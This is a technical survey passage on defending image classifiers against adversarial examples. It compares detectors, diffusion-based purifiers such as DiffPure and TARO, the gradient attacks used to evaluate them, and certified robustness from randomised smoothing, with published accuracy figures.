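One CIFAR-10 detector had error rates of 20%, 19% and 5% for ℓ2 attacks of size 4, which implies a classifier with at least 56% robust accuracy at size 2. The best known classifier had 10% at that size. The table gives more examples, using the best classifiers available at the time.

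| Detector | Dataset and detector's budget | Implied robust accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST, ℓ2 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, ℓ2 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Li and colleagues' generative classifier | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |
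| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

Tramèr checked 14 detectors and found that the results reported for 12 of them, if they held against every attack, would imply a classifier far more robust than any known one. None of those detectors' developers had claimed such a breakthrough, and most had tested only fixed attacks. A weak detector can still pass this check. Roth and colleagues' claim looked plausible, but the adaptive attack described earlier defeated their detector.

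Provable results fit the theorem closely. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier in the comparison had 39% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. A certified detector had similar accuracy at twice those budgets, with 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. The ability to reject images therefore seems to about double the budget at which a given accuracy can be certified.

### A verifier trained on adaptive attacks

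*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) leaves the classifier fixed and trains a copy of it, the verifier, to check its predictions. The system rejects an image if the verifier assigns too low a probability to the class the classifier chose. The verifier trains on adversarial examples, so the method still requires adversarial training, but of a second network rather than the classifier.

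Each training example is generated with seven steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255. The attack pushes the classifier towards a wrong class, pushes the verifier away from the true class, and makes the classifier's internal activations resemble the wrong class's "signatures", the typical activation patterns of its clean images. The verifier then learns to give the true label for the altered image while staying close to the original classifier on clean images. Once trained, the system needs only one pass through each network and does not use the signatures.

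Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked the classifier and verifier together with 80 steps of PGD. On CIFAR-10, the system accepted 57.2% of the successful adversarial examples and rejected 5.6% of clean images. If one in 1,000 images were adversarial, fewer than 1% of the images it rejected would be attacks. Four simpler detectors, based on the classifier's confidence or internal features, accepted 98% to 100% of successful adversarial examples when attacked directly. The attacks made these detectors' scores misleading. The AUC for the classifier's top probability was 2.7%, so adversarial images nearly always scored as more normal than clean ones.

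The improvement comes from adversarial training, not from the signatures. The verifier accepted 99.8% of adversarial examples without adaptive training. When only the signatures were removed, it accepted 51.1%, which is fewer than the full method accepted, but its accuracy on clean images was also lower.

Two other ℓ∞ attacks gave almost the same results as PGD, but both use gradients of the combined system, so they are not very independent checks. The protection also depends heavily on the norm. Under a Carlini–Wagner attack with an ℓ2 limit of 3.0, six times the usual size, the system accepted 95.6% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10. The tests assigned each example a target class, and an attacker who could choose the easiest wrong class would probably do better.

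A simpler way to use adversarial training would be to run a robust classifier alongside the ordinary one and reject any image on which they disagree. The leading CIFAR-10 network has 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far's ordinary classifier gets 7% of clean images wrong. If the 73.71% is accurate, robust accuracy with detection would therefore be at least about 67%. However, the two networks could disagree on up to 13% of clean images, and the robust one is much larger and was trained on far more data. A fair test of the verifier would compare it with an adversarially trained classifier of the same size that used the same training images.

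## Purifying images with generative models

A purifier tries to repair a suspicious image, whereas a detector can only reject it. The purifier replaces the image with a similar but more natural one and passes the result to the existing classifier. Natural images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. If an attack pushes an image out of that part, moving the image back should remove the perturbation. Many detectors also relied on the assumption that attacks push images out of that part, which did not always hold.

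Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, write the purifier's task as a balance between two aims. Given a received image x′ and the distribution p of natural images, it looks for the image u that minimises

‖u − x′‖₂² / 2σ² − λ log p(u)

The first term preserves the image's content, and the second makes the image more natural. Nobody knows p exactly, so the defender estimates it with a generative model trained on clean images. The defender doesn't need a new classifier or any assumptions about the attack, but has to run the generative model on every image.

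### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

PixelDefend used a model that predicts each pixel value from the values before it, and replaced each value in turn with the most probable one within a small range. Its developers claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031, but Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 9% in 2018 with BPDA. Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the nearest one its generator can produce, kept 55% accuracy under their attack, but this was on MNIST, a much easier dataset.

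### DiffPure

Nie and colleagues revived the idea in 2022 with diffusion models, a much stronger kind of image generator. In training, a program adds random noise of varying strength to clean images, and a network learns to predict the noise. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. DiffPure starts from a partly noisy version of the received image instead:

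1. Choose a time t\* between 0 (no noise) and 1 (pure noise). Nie and colleagues used 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.15 for ImageNet.
2. Add all the noise for that time at once: x(t\*) = √α(t\*) · x′ + √(1 − α(t\*)) · ε. Here ε is standard normal noise, and α(t) falls from 1 towards 0 as t rises.
3. Run the diffusion backwards from t\* to 0 in short steps of length h.
4. Classify the resulting image, x(0).

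Each backward step computes

x(t − h) = x(t) + ½β(t) · [x(t) + 2s(x(t), t)] · h + √(β(t)h) · z

where β(t) is the rate at which the forward process adds noise and z is fresh random noise. The network supplies s, called the score, which estimates the direction in which the noisy image would become more probable. With h = 0.001, purifying a CIFAR-10 image takes 100 steps.

Nie and colleagues reported that an ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10 with purification reached 89.02% clean accuracy and 70.64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Adversarially trained networks of the same design reach about 65% robust accuracy, so purification seemed to have overtaken adversarial training.

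### How much the noise hides

The theoretical case for DiffPure is that noise makes the clean image and the attacked one hard to tell apart. After step 2, each image has become a cloud of possible noisy images. The two clouds have the same spread, and their centres are √α · δ apart. A standard measure of the difference between them, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

α‖δ‖₂² / (2(1 − α))

It shrinks towards zero as α falls. If the clouds nearly coincide, any denoiser must give nearly the same results for both.

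At the noise level DiffPure uses, they are far from coinciding. With the noise schedule that Lee and Kim give, α is about 0.90 at t\* = 0.1. On the scale of an image file, the noise then has a standard deviation of about 43/255 per value, five times the attacker's budget. But the noise is random and the perturbation is coordinated. Diffusion models usually scale pixel values from −1 to 1, which doubles the ℓ2 length of a full 8/255 perturbation from 1.74 to 3.48. The distance between the two centres is therefore

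√0.90 × 3.48 / √0.10 ≈ 10 standard deviations

so the clouds hardly overlap. The linear classifier from earlier shows the same thing, because the perturbation shifts its score by 0.96 and this noise shifts it by only about 0.09. Even at the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the centres are three standard deviations apart. More noise would bring them closer, but would also erase detail that the classifier needs. DiffPure's protection therefore depends mostly on whether the denoising network discards the perturbation along with the noise.

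The purifier is a neural network and can be attacked like any other. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) prove that backpropagating the classifier's loss through the purifier steers it towards producing images that the classifier gets wrong. They describe this as optimising the purifier's weights, although the weights stay fixed and only the input changes. The proof establishes the direction of the attack, but how far the attack can get within a given budget has to be measured.

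### Differentiating through a hundred steps

Kang, Song and Li (2023) give three reasons in *DiffAttack* why the robustness of diffusion-based purification is hard to measure. Purification runs a network repeatedly, which creates a chain of thousands of layers along which gradients can vanish or explode. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate values of every layer, so its memory use grows with the number of purification steps. Each purification also draws new noise, so the gradient changes every time.

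Averaging over draws with EOT deals with the randomness. For the long chain, attackers have tried four methods:

- **BPDA**, with the identity as its substitute, needs little memory but ignores everything the purifier does.
- **The adjoint method**, which Nie and colleagues used, treats purification as a continuous process and solves a second differential equation to recover the gradient. It is exact in theory, but a numerical solver introduces errors.
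- **The surrogate process**, from Lee and Kim, removes the same total noise in fewer, longer steps, such as 10 instead of 100. Ordinary backpropagation then fits in memory. The gradient is exact for the shortened purifier and approximate for the real one, which still judges the finished image.
- **Gradient checkpointing** gives the exact gradient of the real purifier. The program stores only the image and the noise at each step. It then works backwards, recomputing one step at a time and discarding that step's internal values once it has differentiated them.

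Checkpointing applies the chain rule once per step:

∂L/∂x(t) = ∂L/∂x(t − h) · ∂x(t − h)/∂x(t)

In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) found that their memory-efficient way of computing full gradients roughly doubles the running time but keeps memory use constant. Ordinary backpropagation through one of their purifiers ran out of memory after 150 steps. Their attack on DiffPure still took nine days per experiment, which explains why all the tests use a few hundred images at most.

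### From 71% to 42%

The table gives published results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, all using a WideResNet-28-10. Some tests purify each finished adversarial image once. Du and colleagues also average the classifier's logits over 50 purifications, which removes most of the random variation.

| Test | Gradient | Images | One purification | Average of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
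| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | 512 | 70.64% | not given |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | 512 | 46.84% | not given |
| Kang and colleagues | Adjoint, with an extra loss | not given | 46.88% | not given |
| Kassis and colleagues | Checkpointing | 256 | 48.05% | not given |
| Du and colleagues, Auto-PGD | Checkpointing | 510 | 45.69% | 42.75% |
| Du and colleagues, PGD | Checkpointing | 510 | 43.53% | 41.76% |

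Lee and Kim ran 200 steps of PGD, averaged over 20 draws per step, and repeated the test five times. DiffPure had kept 74.38% under the same attack with adjoint gradients, so the better gradient lowered its accuracy by more than 27 points. They found the same pattern in other purifiers. ADP, which follows the score with added noise, fell from 66.91% under BPDA to 33.48%. GDMP, a diffusion purifier that steers each step towards the received image, fell from 75.59% to 24.06%. Attacking through DISCO, the preprocessing network whose AutoAttack results looked doubtful, reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0.00%.

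DiffAttack adds a second term to the loss that pushes the purifier's partly denoised images away from the noisy images at the matching steps of the noising process. This gives the attacker a useful signal before the end of the denoising chain. Kang and colleagues also describe a form of checkpointing, but both later teams say that the attack on DiffPure still used adjoint gradients. The published percentages are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests a sample of about 128 images and a standard error of more than four points.

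The 46.88% also depends on how the attack is scored, because counting successes while the attack is still running rewards lucky draws. Du and colleagues ran several attacks themselves and scored the saved images with 50 new purifications each:

| Gradient | Accuracy, average of 50 |
|---|---|
| Adjoint | 91.67% |
| BPDA | 86.08% |
| DiffAttack | 61.57% |
| Surrogate | 50.59% |
| Checkpointing, PGD | 41.76% |

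This is the best evidence that exact gradients matter, because all the rows are scored the same way. They also use the same 510 images, except for the adjoint test. The paper gives a sample of 100 for that test, but the percentages fit a sample of 60. Clean accuracy was about six percentage points lower in the surrogate test, which may therefore have used a slightly different purifier. Surrogate gradients are still useful for a quick check because they took about four minutes per image, compared with 18 for checkpointing. The adjoint method took 23 minutes and did worst.

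A single purification is unreliable. In three repeated attacks on the same 60 images, accuracy ranged from 48.33% to 58.33% with one purification and from 55.00% to 58.33% with 50 purifications.

On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, Nie and colleagues reported 40.93% robust accuracy for a ResNet-50 with purified inputs. DiffAttack lowered this to 28.13%, and Du and colleagues lowered it to 22% on 100 images. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 has about 35% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy is 64%, compared with 77% for the one with purified inputs.

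### Errors in the gradient code

Checkpointing gives exact gradients only if the backward pass repeats the forward pass exactly. Liu and colleagues used it and still measured 62.11% for DiffPure. Kassis and colleagues got 48.05% with just ten attack steps, and traced the weakness of earlier attacks to several faults:

- A widely used software library stored the time t in a different number format from the checkpointing code. The rounding differences accumulated until, at t\* = 0.1, the error was as large as the gradient itself.
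- The code for DiffHammer, another attack on purifiers, ran the purifier in steps of 0.01 but computed gradients as if the steps were 0.02 long.
- For guided purifiers such as GDMP, attacks ignored the way the received image influences every step. On one image, this made the error more than 10,000 times as large as the correct gradient.
- Most attacks averaged over only 10 to 20 draws, though the gradient kept getting steadier up to about 64.

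DiffHammer is based on the assumption that only some purification runs are easy to fool, and it concentrates on those. Its developers counted an attack as successful if any of ten purifications led to a wrong classification, which models an attacker who can resubmit an image. Kassis and colleagues repeated three of the attacks with corrected gradients on 256 CIFAR-10 images, using a larger classifier, and also scored them by majority vote over the ten purifications.

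| Attack on DiffPure | Any of ten wrong, earlier code | Any of ten wrong, corrected | Majority vote, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss gradient alone | 36.91% | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| DiffAttack | 33.79% | 15.63% | 39.45% |
| DiffHammer | 22.66% | 10.16% | 38.28% |

Under the same any-of-ten rule, BPDA reduced robust accuracy to 32.81%. It was a stronger attack than the one using the supposedly exact gradients in the earlier code, which is a clear sign that those gradients were wrong.

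Kassis and colleagues conclude that the special features of DiffAttack and DiffHammer add nothing once the gradients are correct. The majority-vote results support this conclusion, since DiffHammer leads by only three images out of 256. But under the any-of-ten rule it leads by 18 images, which is harder to attribute to chance and is what its design should produce. Against GDMP it had no such lead, and it was clearly worse under the majority vote.

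The any-of-ten figures exaggerate the weakness of a single purification. The program checks ten purifications after every attack step, for up to 100 steps, so an image can be purified 1,000 times, enough for many unmodified images to fail by chance. The vote better measures how well the perturbation itself works. With 128 purifications per vote, DiffPure kept 47.72% accuracy, even though the attacker also averaged over 128 draws.

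### Energy-based purification

An energy-based model assigns each image u a number U(u), its energy, which is low for natural images:

p(u) = exp(−U(u)) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To purify an image, the defender repeatedly moves it downhill in energy and adds a little noise z:

uₖ₊₁ = uₖ − (η²/2) ∇U(uₖ) + ηz

In 2021, Hill, Mitchell and Zhu proposed a defence that takes 1,500 such steps. They reported 54.90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under BPDA, then the practical choice of attack for such a long chain.

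Each step already contains a gradient, so an attacker who differentiates it needs the second derivative of U. The original network used leaky ReLU, an activation function made of two straight lines that meet at a corner, so this second derivative is zero almost everywhere. The computed derivative of each step is then 1, as BPDA assumes, and checkpointing gives the attacker no advantage over BPDA. This is another case of shattered gradients, because the energy surface does curve, but only at the corners.

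Du, Hill and colleagues trained a new energy model with the same structure but a smooth activation function. Its accuracy was 84.51% on clean images, 49.80% under BPDA and 6.08% under full gradients. The comparison with the original 54.90% is less exact because that figure comes from a different trained model. They re-tested the original model only with BPDA, which left 53.50% accuracy, and left attacks on non-smooth models to future work. An attacker could try running the original network forwards and using the smooth activation only to compute gradients. The smooth model's drop to 6.08% suggests that this would work, but that figure does not measure the original model's robust accuracy.

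### What survives, and what newer purifiers claim

DiffPure has not failed as completely. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, an undefended network scores 0%, while DiffPure keeps about 42% accuracy under the strongest like-for-like attack without retraining the classifier. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, it kept 77.65% when Du and colleagues averaged over 50 purifications. But adversarially trained networks of the same design keep about 65% in ℓ∞ and 85% in ℓ2, and they classify an image in one pass.

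The purifier's training data also has to include the right kind of picture. Du and colleagues tested a related purifier whose diffusion model works in discrete steps. Accuracy under attack was 35.48% when the purifier was trained on CIFAR-10, but 7.65% when it was trained on a dataset of food. Training on a mixture of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures gave 37.89%, so broadening the training set did not reduce accuracy in this test.

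Papers on later purifiers, including ADBM, NADD and TARO, claim greater robustness. ADBM retrains the diffusion model to turn noisy adversarial images back into the clean originals. Wesego and Rooshenas list it at 70.51% under BPDA, but they list DiffPure at 81.40% in the same test, which is therefore weak evidence of how robust either one is.

MimicDiffusion is a reason to be cautious about reported robustness. It generates a new picture from pure noise and uses the received image only to guide each step. The guidance is itself a gradient, and standard software discards the derivative of a gradient unless set to keep it. The attacks in the original tests therefore had almost no useful signal, and the reported robust accuracy was 92.67%. Kassis and colleagues restored the missing derivatives and measured 25.78% under a majority vote of 128 purifications, and 2.73% when a single wrong answer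 counted as a failure.

TARO also runs an optimisation for each image. In its simplest form, TARO-2, each step works as follows:

1. Add weak noise to one copy of the current image and strong noise to another.
2. Denoise each copy with a single run of the diffusion model. The first result, u_f, keeps fine detail, and the second, u_c, keeps only the broad structure.
3. Combine them into a target, u_c + γ(u_f − u_c).
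4. Move the current image towards the target.

If γ is above 1, the target goes beyond the detailed version. For example, with γ = 1.5, a pixel value of 0.60 in u_f and 0.50 in u_c gives a target of 0.65. In one set of tests, robust accuracy fell from 87.04% at γ = 1.5 to 55.79% at γ = 3.

Wesego and Rooshenas warn that an attack on such a purifier will severely overstate robustness unless it differentiates through the inner optimisation, including higher-order derivatives. MimicDiffusion shows that the warning is sound, but Wesego and Rooshenas did not follow it in their main test, which used 20 steps of PGD with a one-step approximation of the gradient. They did follow it in a smaller test on 128 images, where they ran AutoAttack through the whole optimisation. The table compares the two tests on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Score-Opt-O is an older purifier that uses one noise level at a time. AAOpt,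 an earlier method by Wesego and Rooshenas, adds a model of typical perturbations trained on generated attacks, and TARO-2-AA combines that model with TARO-2.

| Purifier | PGD, approximate gradient | AutoAttack, full gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Score-Opt-O | 64.96% | 74.22% |
| AAOpt | 85.12% | 85.54% |
| TARO-2 | 88.27% | 71.09% |
| TARO-2-AA | 86.91% | 87.50% |

TARO-2 scores 17 points lower under the full gradient than under the approximation, which puts it below the older Score-Opt-O, so its reported 88% overstates its robustness. The other three score no worse under the full gradient, and Score-Opt-O scores nine points better, although a stronger attack should not raise a defence's score. The standard error is three to four points, so chance may explain some of this result, but the choice of attack is a more likely cause. Lee and Kim had found AutoAttack 17 points weaker than PGD against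 DiffPure and 26 points weaker against ADP.

In step 4, TARO's code treats the target as a constant, although the target depends on the current image. An attack that copies this shortcut loses the gradient path through the diffusion model. Wesego and Rooshenas checked for this problem by removing the shortcut, and TARO-2's score fell only from 88.27% to 86.51%. But the 88.27% figure comes from the approximate attack, so the comparison can't show what effect full gradients would have.

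If the 87.50% for TARO-2-AA were right, an ordinarily trained classifier with a purifier would beat the best adversarially trained network on RobustBench by 14 points and lose less than four points of accuracy under attack. A claim that large should be tested with a long PGD attack that uses exact gradients, averaged over many random draws, and is scored on new draws. Until someone reports that test, 71.09% is the better figure for TARO-2, though it too is only an upper bound on accuracy under attack.

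### Smooth changes outside the pixel budget

The attacks behind all the figures so far limit either the change to each pixel value or the total change in ℓ2 norm. Kassis and colleagues also built an attack that instead keeps the altered image within 0.05 of the original on LPIPS, a measure that uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look to a person. Because this limit is of a different kind, the attack's results can't be ranked with the earlier figures.

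Ordinary attacks change each pixel almost independently of its neighbours, and DiffPure's noise can mask these fine-grained changes. The new attack passes the image through a series of learned filters, each of which replaces every pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The weights vary across the image, so the attack can alter unimportant regions more than conspicuous ones. The resulting changes are smooth and spread over many pixels, and the purifier tends to preserve them as part of the picture.

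The attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 3% on CIFAR-10 with a majority vote over 128 purifications, and to 0% on ImageNet with a vote over eight. Replacing the CIFAR-10 classifier with an adversarially trained one did not help; accuracy was 0.78%.

Wesego and Rooshenas tried the same kind of attack on 64 images and report 90.10% accuracy for TARO-2-AA, compared with 0.0% for a version of DiffPure. That is almost TARO-2-AA's clean accuracy, so the attack had hardly any effect. Either the purifier removes smooth changes that defeat DiffPure completely, or the attack's gradients did not get through the inner optimisation. TARO-2-AA also kept 94.7% accuracy on images made to fool DiffPure, but this transfer attack can't show which explanation is right because it never uses TARO's gradients.

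## Guarantees from voting over noisy copies of an image

DiffPure adds noise to an image but does not guarantee that an attack can't steer the denoiser. Randomised smoothing also adds noise, but it classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes a majority vote. The size of the majority determines a radius within which no perturbation can change the winning class.

### The smoothed classifier

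Let f be any classifier, called the base classifier, and let v be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ for each pixel value. The smoothed classifier g returns the most likely answer under that noise:

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + v) = c) is largest

Lécuyer and colleagues proved the first guarantee for g, and Li and colleagues strengthened it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then found the largest radius that the vote shares alone can justify. Suppose f returns the leading class with probability at least p_A and every other class with probability at most p_B. Then g gives the same answer for every perturbation shorter than

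R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

in the ℓ2 norm. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The other classes can share at most 1 − p_A between them, and using that as p_B simplifies the formula to

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58, slightly more than the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10.

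### The worst case is a flat boundary

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. Suppose f labels 99% of the noisy copies of an image "dog" and 1% "cat". Adding a perturbation δ to the image shifts every noisy copy by δ. Nothing else is known about f, so the proof must hold for the worst case, which is the classifier that labels 99% of the original copies "dog" but the fewest possible shifted copies "dog".

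The worst classifier should say "cat" at the points that the move makes much more likely. The ratio of a point's probability after the move to its probability before the move rises steadily in the direction of δ and stays constant at right angles to δ. The worst classifier therefore says "cat" everywhere beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Cohen and colleagues prove this with an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about the best way to tell two distributions apart.

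The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from the original image, and the perturbation brings the centre of the cloud closer to it by ‖δ‖₂. In the worst case, the share of votes for "dog" is then

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

In the example, this share falls from 99% to 91% at a distance of 0.25, to 63% at 0.5, and to 50% at 0.58, where the guarantee ends. The bound is also a Lipschitz certificate for g, since Φ⁻¹ of the vote share changes by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ, but it does not restrict how f is built.

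For a linear classifier, the certified radius R equals the distance to the decision boundary. In the earlier example, with 3,072 weights of size 0.01 and a score of 0.5, that distance was 0.90. Noise with σ = 0.25 gives the score a standard deviation of 0.25 × 0.554 ≈ 0.139, where 0.554 is the L2 norm of the weights. The score is therefore 3.61 standard deviations from zero, and R = 0.25 × 3.61 ≈ 0.90.

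### Counting the votes

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Use the count to compute a lower bound on p_A that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If the bound exceeds 0.5, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

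Step 2 needs new samples because a class that leads the first count partly by luck would have an inflated share in that count. If 99,100 of the 100,000 votes go to the candidate, the lower bound is about 0.990 and the radius is the 0.58 computed above. With 991 votes out of 1,000, the bound drops to about 0.978 and the radius to 0.50.

The number of votes also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound is only

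0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993

and Φ⁻¹ of that is about 3.81. The radius can't exceed 3.81σ, or 0.95 for σ = 0.25, even if f gives the same answer for every possible image. Ten times as many votes would raise the limit only to about 4.35σ. Certifying large radii therefore requires more noise.

Predicting an image's class takes far fewer votes than certifying the prediction. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify an image but 0.15 seconds to classify one with 100 votes. The prediction procedure abstains when the vote is too close, and it abstained on 12% of images with 100 votes and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this with a perturbation just inside the certified radius that leaves the correct class barely ahead. The correct class still wins the full vote, but a system that samples only some of the votes will often abstain.

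### Making the base classifier cope with noise

The theorem holds for any f, but the radius is useful only if f classifies noisy images correctly. The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. With σ = 0.25, a typical noise vector has an ℓ2 length of 0.25 × √3,072 ≈ 14 on CIFAR-10 and about 97 on ImageNet. An ordinary classifier is not trained on such images. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) smoothed an ordinary ResNet-50 and could certify only 4% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5.

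Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on images with added Gaussian noise and reached a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5. The method doesn't use adversarial examples, but it does require retraining the classifier.

Salman and colleagues instead left the classifier unchanged and put a denoiser D in front of it. The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, so it also applies to the combination f(D(x + v)). They trained D to preserve the classifier's original label, not just to restore the pixels. This raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 4% to 33%, or to 31% when they had no access to the classifier's internals and trained D with substitute classifiers. They also applied the method to four commercial image-classification services.

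This denoiser only has to remove the random noise that the defender added, not the attacker's perturbation, which a purifier must remove. If it does this badly, the vote is closer and the certified radius shrinks, but the guarantee still holds.

### Certification with a ready-made diffusion model

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a publicly available diffusion model. With α as in the description of DiffPure, and smoothing noise of standard deviation s, they choose the time step at which

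s² = (1 − α) / α

and multiply the noisy image by √α. On the diffusion model's scale from −1 to 1, σ = 0.25 becomes s = 0.5, which gives α = 0.8. The model then estimates the clean image in a single pass, and an ordinary classifier labels the result.

Carlini and colleagues found that denoising in many steps, as DiffPure does, produces sharper pictures than a single pass but can add details that belong to another class. The single-pass picture is blurry but mostly faithful. Multi-step denoising isn't always worse, since a sampler that adds no new noise raised a WideResNet's accuracy on heavily noised CIFAR-10 images from 35.8% to 53.8%, though it needed 35 passes per noisy copy.

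On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 76.7% at a radius of 0.25, 63.0% at 0.5, 45.3% at 0.75 and 32.1% at 1. Much of this accuracy came from using a classifier pre-trained on a larger dataset. A WideResNet trained only on CIFAR-10 reached 70.6%, 55.7%, 40.0% and 26.1%, no better than earlier networks trained specially for smoothing. Fine-tuning the WideResNet on denoised images made up the difference.

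In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) took fine-tuning further to address the denoiser's errors, which produce images unlike those the classifier was trained on. They used a gradient step to find noise that makes these errors especially harmful, then trained the classifier on the resulting images. The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet. "Best earlier" is the highest result that Carlini and colleagues list for networks trained specially for smoothing.

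| ℓ2 radius | Cohen and colleagues | Best earlier | Carlini and colleagues, unchanged classifier | Fine-tuned on random noise | Fine-tuned on worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 57.0% | 71.1% | 68% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 44.6% | 54.3% | 59% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 39.8% | 38.1% | 49% | 56% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 30.4% | 29.5% | 39% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 23.4% | 13.1% | 22% | 29% |

Each figure uses the best σ for that radius, so no column describes a single classifier. The version of Carlini and colleagues' system that certifies 71.1% at 0.5 certifies nothing at 1.0, because the number of votes limits the radius it can certify. Their unchanged classifier does clearly better than specially trained networks at small radii, but slightly worse at 1.5 and 2 and much worse at 3. With the 10,000 votes per image they used on ImageNet, σ = 1 and a failure probability of 0.1%, certifying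 a radius of 3 requires at least 9,997 votes to agree.

The last two columns come from Hedayatnia and colleagues, who tested only 100 images, so the standard error is up to five percentage points. The last column also involves a form of adversarial training, because the noise was chosen with a gradient. The fine-tuned column is therefore the fairer measure of what this approach can do without adversarial training.

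Two other methods improve on Carlini and colleagues' results. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) keeps the pre-trained classifier and uses guided denoising, which improves certified accuracy mainly at high noise levels. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) train a single network to produce similar internal representations of an image at neighbouring noise levels, then fine-tune it to classify noisy images directly. They report certified accuracy on ImageNet 5.3 points higher on average than Carlini and colleagues', and up to 11.6 points higher at large radii. But this network needs its own pre-training, so the method can't protect an existing classifier.

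### Reducing the number of evaluations

Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 system processes 825 noisy images per second on a data-centre graphics processor, so 100,000 votes take about two minutes. Certifying all 10,000 test images at one noise level would take about two weeks on one such processor. Multi-step denoising is much slower. Lei and colleagues found that an earlier method of this kind took 52 minutes to certify one ImageNet image with 10,000 votes. Their own network needs no separate denoiser and, on average, uses about 85 times less computation than diffusion-based methods.

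In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the repeated passes. They approximate most of the network by a linear function around the image and calculate how noise would spread the logits. They then draw the votes from a probability distribution fitted to that spread. They report speed-ups of up to 494 times on small devices and higher certified accuracy than ordinary smoothing, without training on noise.

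These results should be read differently from the others because Lin and colleagues' confidence bound covers only the error from sampling the fitted distribution, while Cohen and colleagues' theorem needs a bound on how f votes on real noisy images. The linear approximation is meant for small noise, but noise with σ = 0.25 has a length of about 97 on ImageNet. An ordinary network often fails on such noise, and a calculation based on its behaviour near the clean image may miss this. Counting real votes on a sample of images would show how often the fitted distribution overstates p_A.

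### Why the guarantee is weak in ℓ∞

Like the Lipschitz certificates, an ℓ2 radius from smoothing covers only small ℓ∞ changes. The usual ℓ∞ budgets allow perturbations of ℓ2 length up to 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 × √150,528 ≈ 6.1 on a 224-by-224 ImageNet picture, well above the radii at which smoothing certifies most images. The 29% of ImageNet images certified at a radius of 3 are certified only against changes of up to about 2/255 per value, half the usual budget. With 100,000 votes, a radius of 6.1 would need noise with σ of at least 1.6, more than the whole range from black to white.

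Other noise distributions don't solve the problem. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) shows that for a broad class of distributions that draw each pixel value's noise independently, the largest ℓ∞ radius that smoothing can certify shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of pixel values. No choice within the generalised Gaussian family beats ordinary Gaussian noise by more than a constant factor. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that if a noise distribution guarantees ℓ∞ robustness at radius ε for every base classifier, its noise must grow in proportion to ε√d for 99% of the pixel values. In a large enough image, this noise overwhelms the content.

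These results concern methods that use only how often the base classifier f gives each answer. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) finds a similar limit and suggests collecting more information about f to get around it.

Image size matters less for ℓ2 guarantees. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a result that, for any continuous noise distribution symmetric about zero, the certified ℓ2 radius is less than 5L/√d, where L is roughly the length that a share p_A of the noise vectors do not exceed. For Gaussian noise, L is close to σ√d, so the bound is about 5σ regardless of image size. Cohen and colleagues also note that larger images can tolerate a larger σ. For example, averaging each 4-by-4 block of a 224-by-224 image produces a 56-by-56 image with a quarter of the noise, so the object remains recognisable.

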